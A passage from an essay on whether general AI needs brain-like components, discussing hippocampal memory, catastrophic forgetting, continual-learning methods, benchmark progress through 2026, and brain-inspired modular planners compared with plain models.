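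This history shows that AI could get a long way without copying the brain, but not that it can reach general intelligence without doing so. According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, calls roughly 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling and thinks another age of research begins in 2026. But new research could lead to better training methods without producing anything that resembles a brain circuit.

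### Long-term memory

Long-term memory is a good test of the whole argument because neuroscientists understand it fairly well, language models clearly lack it, and developers have tried several substitutes.

In 1953 a surgeon removed most of the hippocampus and some neighbouring tissue from both sides of Henry Molaison's brain to treat his epilepsy. Afterwards Molaison could hold a conversation and remember his childhood, but he forgot almost everything new within a few minutes. Damage to the hippocampus also tends to erase recent memories more than old ones, which suggests that memories depend on it less as they age.

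In 1995 James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly explained this with two learning systems. The hippocampus stores an episode after a single experience, using patterns of activity that overlap very little. The cortex changes its connections only slightly with each experience, so it learns what many experiences have in common. During sleep and rest the hippocampus reactivates recent episodes, and the cortex learns them gradually, mixed with older material.

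The cortex can't learn quickly by itself, because learning something new quickly would damage what it already knows. McClelland and colleagues showed this with a network that knew about animals and plants and then had to learn about penguins. A much simpler network has the same problem. Suppose it predicts whether an animal can fly by adding the weights of the animal's features. "Bird" has a weight of 1 and each species has a weight of 0, so the network correctly predicts 1 for a robin, but it also predicts 1 for a penguin, which should be 0.

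If the network now trains only on penguins, the "bird" and "penguin" weights both fall until they cancel out, at 0.5 and −0.5. The prediction for a penguin is then correct, but the prediction for a robin has dropped to 0.5. If training instead alternates between penguins and robins in small steps, the weights settle at about 0.67 for "bird", 0.33 for "robin" and −0.67 for "penguin", and both predictions are correct. The prediction for a sparrow, which was left out of this training, is now 0.67. The network forgets whatever it doesn't rehearse, which is why the brain needs somewhere to keep new episodes until the cortex can mix them in.

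A language model has nothing like this after release, because its parameters normally stay fixed. It can use new information only while that information is in its context window, the span of text it can process at once. Several models have windows of a million tokens, or about 750,000 words. Someone who hears or reads 2,000 words an hour would reach that total in 375 hours, a little over nine working weeks. Long windows also need a lot of memory. For the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, the keys and values for a million tokens would take up about 330 gigabytes, more than twice as much as the model's parameters.

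#### Does general intelligence need it?

One way to defend premise 4 is to include memory in the definition of general intelligence, as Dan Hendrycks and colleagues did in *A Definition of AGI* (October 2025). The paper compares AI systems with a well-educated adult on ten abilities worth 10% each. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, but both got zero for storing new long-term memories. A model that was perfect at everything else but couldn't store memories would score 90%, so premise 4 is true of memory by definition. Hendrycks and colleagues also regard very long context windows as a way of hiding the weakness, so they would not accept them as a substitute.

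The evidence from people is more complicated. Molaison's IQ was 112 after his operation, so losing the hippocampus as an adult left his reasoning intact. In 1997 Faraneh Vargha-Khadem and colleagues described three young people whose hippocampus had been damaged at birth or in childhood. They couldn't reliably remember what had happened that day, yet they attended ordinary schools, learned to read, and had roughly average factual knowledge. So a person can develop fairly normal intelligence with very little of the fast system, provided the slow one still works.

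A frozen language model lacks even the slow learning that these patients kept. Molaison got better at tracing a shape in a mirror over several days, though he didn't remember practising. An AI that could never learn anything lasting after its release couldn't do the full range of human work, which includes jobs that take months to learn. Premise 4 is therefore plausible if C's function is lasting learning of some kind, but doubtful if that function is specifically what the hippocampus does.

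#### What could replace it

Developers can continue training a model on new text. In 2024 Adam Ibrahim and colleagues showed that this doesn't have to cause much forgetting. They raised the learning rate again, lowered it gradually, and mixed some old data in with the new. When both the old and new data were English text, using 5% old data was enough for models of up to 10 billion parameters to match models retrained from scratch on all the data. Mixing old and new data is the interleaving that McClelland and colleagues described, and it needed no new component. But this training takes place in a data centre on the developer's schedule, so a model won't learn from it what an individual customer said a few days ago.

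An agent can keep notes in files and search them later. Notes can help people with amnesia a great deal. The psychologist Barbara Wilson and colleagues described a man who lost the ability to form new memories after a brain haemorrhage at 20, but went on to live alone and run a small business with the help of notebooks, recordings and alarms. Notes work well for facts, appointments and decisions, but less well for skills such as playing the violin. The agent also has to identify when it needs a note before it can look for it.

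A third approach is to change the parameters while the model is in use. In October 2025 Jessy Lin and colleagues, most of them at Meta, taught a small language model new facts and measured how much its score on older questions dropped. With ordinary training, the score dropped by 89%. The researchers also tried a network with a memory layer made up of a very large number of small slots, and changed only the slots that the network used unusually heavily for the new facts. This network learned as many new facts, but its score on the old questions dropped by only 11%. The memory layer is a separate component, and like the hippocampus it reduces interference by storing different things in different places. The result is therefore fairly good evidence that a built-in component can help.

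Other researchers have added less new structure. In December 2025, Arnuv Tandon and colleagues trained a nearly standard transformer to keep updating some of its parameters as it read a long document. Versions with 3 billion parameters predicted text in documents of up to 128,000 tokens as well as a transformer that could attend to the whole document. But they were much worse at finding a specific detail hidden in the text, as one might expect of a cortex that can learn the gist but has no hippocampus to store individual episodes.

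The table applies the four readings to memory.

| What counts as scaling | How a system could keep new information | Does the four-premise argument succeed for memory? |
|---|---|---|
| Larger pretraining | The developer's next round of training | Yes, for private or very recent information |
| Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning as well | The same, plus the current context window | Yes, for work that outlasts the window |
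| Tools, memory stores and teams of agents as well | Notes and searchable files | Doubtful for facts, more plausible for skills |
| Anything computation can buy | Training during use, or a new memory component | No |

Even on the narrowest reading, the obstacle is developers' choice to freeze the parameters more than a missing brain circuit. They do this partly because an updated model might forget things, develop bad behavior or leak one user's secrets to another. They could let the parameters change without adding a hippocampus, though the experiments suggest that some component for storing episodes would make this easier.

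### What the record supports

If models lacked something that general intelligence needs, their progress on difficult and varied work should eventually stall. It hadn't stalled by late 2026. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Long Phan and colleagues, January 2025) introduced a test of expert questions from many subjects, and the best model got 8% right. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% on the test with tools.

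The exam slightly overstates the change because its makers kept only questions that the models of the time got wrong. It also tests knowledge and reasoning on questions with definite answers, so a model could score very well without being able to stick to a goal for a week.

The Remote Labor Index comes closer to measuring what people mean by general intelligence. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025 with 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, game design and data analysis. The projects took human professionals an average of about 29 hours each. Evaluators judge whether a client would find the AI's work at least as good as the professional's. At first, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of the projects, and more than a third of the failures involved incomplete or malformed work. By November 2026, according to Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.2 had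 reached 41.3% at high effort.

A component that the models lack can't be necessary for the projects they now complete, unless they have a functional equivalent of it. The record therefore counts against any claim that models without built-in executive control can't carry out long, complicated tasks. It provides less evidence about the other 59% of projects. It also provides little evidence about learning on the job, since each project comes with a full brief and the agent doesn't have to get to know a client over several months.

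These results mainly support the readings that include reinforcement learning, reasoning and tools. They don't show that larger pretraining is enough. The 74.2% score depended on tools, and the freelance projects require an agent that can use software. Even in the original exam results, OpenAI's o1, which had been trained to reason at length, scored 8.0%, while GPT-4o scored 2.7%.

Even that conclusion needs some caution, because the leading developers don't publish their full designs. One of them could have added a new kind of memory or control module without saying so. Outsiders can see that the systems have improved enormously, but they can't tell how much of the improvement came from more computation and how much from better architecture.

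### Do brain-inspired modules beat plain models?

The fairest test would give a brain-inspired system and a plain one the same data and computation. The best-known attempt to build a prefrontal cortex for a language model shows why this matters.

In 2025 Taylor Webb, Shanka Subhra Mondal and Ida Momennejad published a planner whose modules are modelled on the roles of the prefrontal cortex and nearby regions. One module divides the goal into subgoals. Another proposes actions, and a monitor, modelled on the anterior cingulate, rejects any that break the rules. Others predict the result of each action, estimate how close it is to the goal, and check whether a subgoal is complete. Every module is the same language model with different instructions. On the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs, GPT-4 solved 11% of three-disc problems on its own and 74% with the modules.

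So dividing up the work can greatly improve planning, even when the network stays the same. But the modular system also used far more computation, because it called GPT-4 many times for each move. By June 2025, models trained to reason at length could solve three-disc puzzles almost every time without modules, as tests by Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple showed. This fits Sutton's pattern, in which a hand-designed structure helps for a while and then more general training catches up.

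The general training also had a limit. A puzzle with n discs takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, so three discs take 7 and ten take 1,023. Shojaee and colleagues found that the reasoning models failed completely at around ten discs, though critics pointed out that listing every move could exceed the models' output limits.

In November 2025 Elliot Meyerson and colleagues got past this with a team of agents built on a small, ordinary model. They solved a 20-disc puzzle, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a single mistake. Each agent handled one move, and several agents voted on it until one answer was ahead by k votes. If a single vote is right with probability p, and the errors are independent, the chance that the vote goes wrong is

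1/(1 + (p/(1 − p))^k)

With p = 0.99 and a lead of three, the chance of an error at each step is about one in a million, and the agents would have a 34% chance of finishing the puzzle without an error. A lead of four reduces the chance of an error at each step to about one in 96 million and raises the chance of success to about 99%. So extra computation can make the system more reliable than its underlying model. But the researchers gave the agents the strategy for solving the puzzle, so the agents only had to carry it out.

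Another brain-inspired design changed the network itself. In June 2025 Guan Wang and colleagues introduced the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, in which a slow module guides a fast one, loosely following the different timescales of brain activity. With only 27 million parameters, it scored 40.3% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles about finding the rule behind a few coloured grids, and outperformed some far larger language models.

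The ARC Prize Foundation, the organisation behind the puzzles, then replaced the two modules with a plain transformer of the same size. Without any tuning, the transformer scored within about five percentage points of the original. Most of the benefit came from a loop that made the network revise its answer repeatedly. In October 2025, Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau dropped the hierarchy and scored 44.6% with a single network of 7 million parameters.

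The brain-inspired system did very well here, but the part taken from the brain contributed little. Someone who had seen only the first result could easily have credited the hierarchy. Lin's memory layer is a better example of a component that improves performance, because the comparison held the amount of new learning constant.

All these experiments used puzzles or small networks, and none compared a modular system with a plain one at the scale of the leading models. Engineers have also spent years tuning plain transformers, so a new module might perform worse in a fair comparison today but better after similar work.
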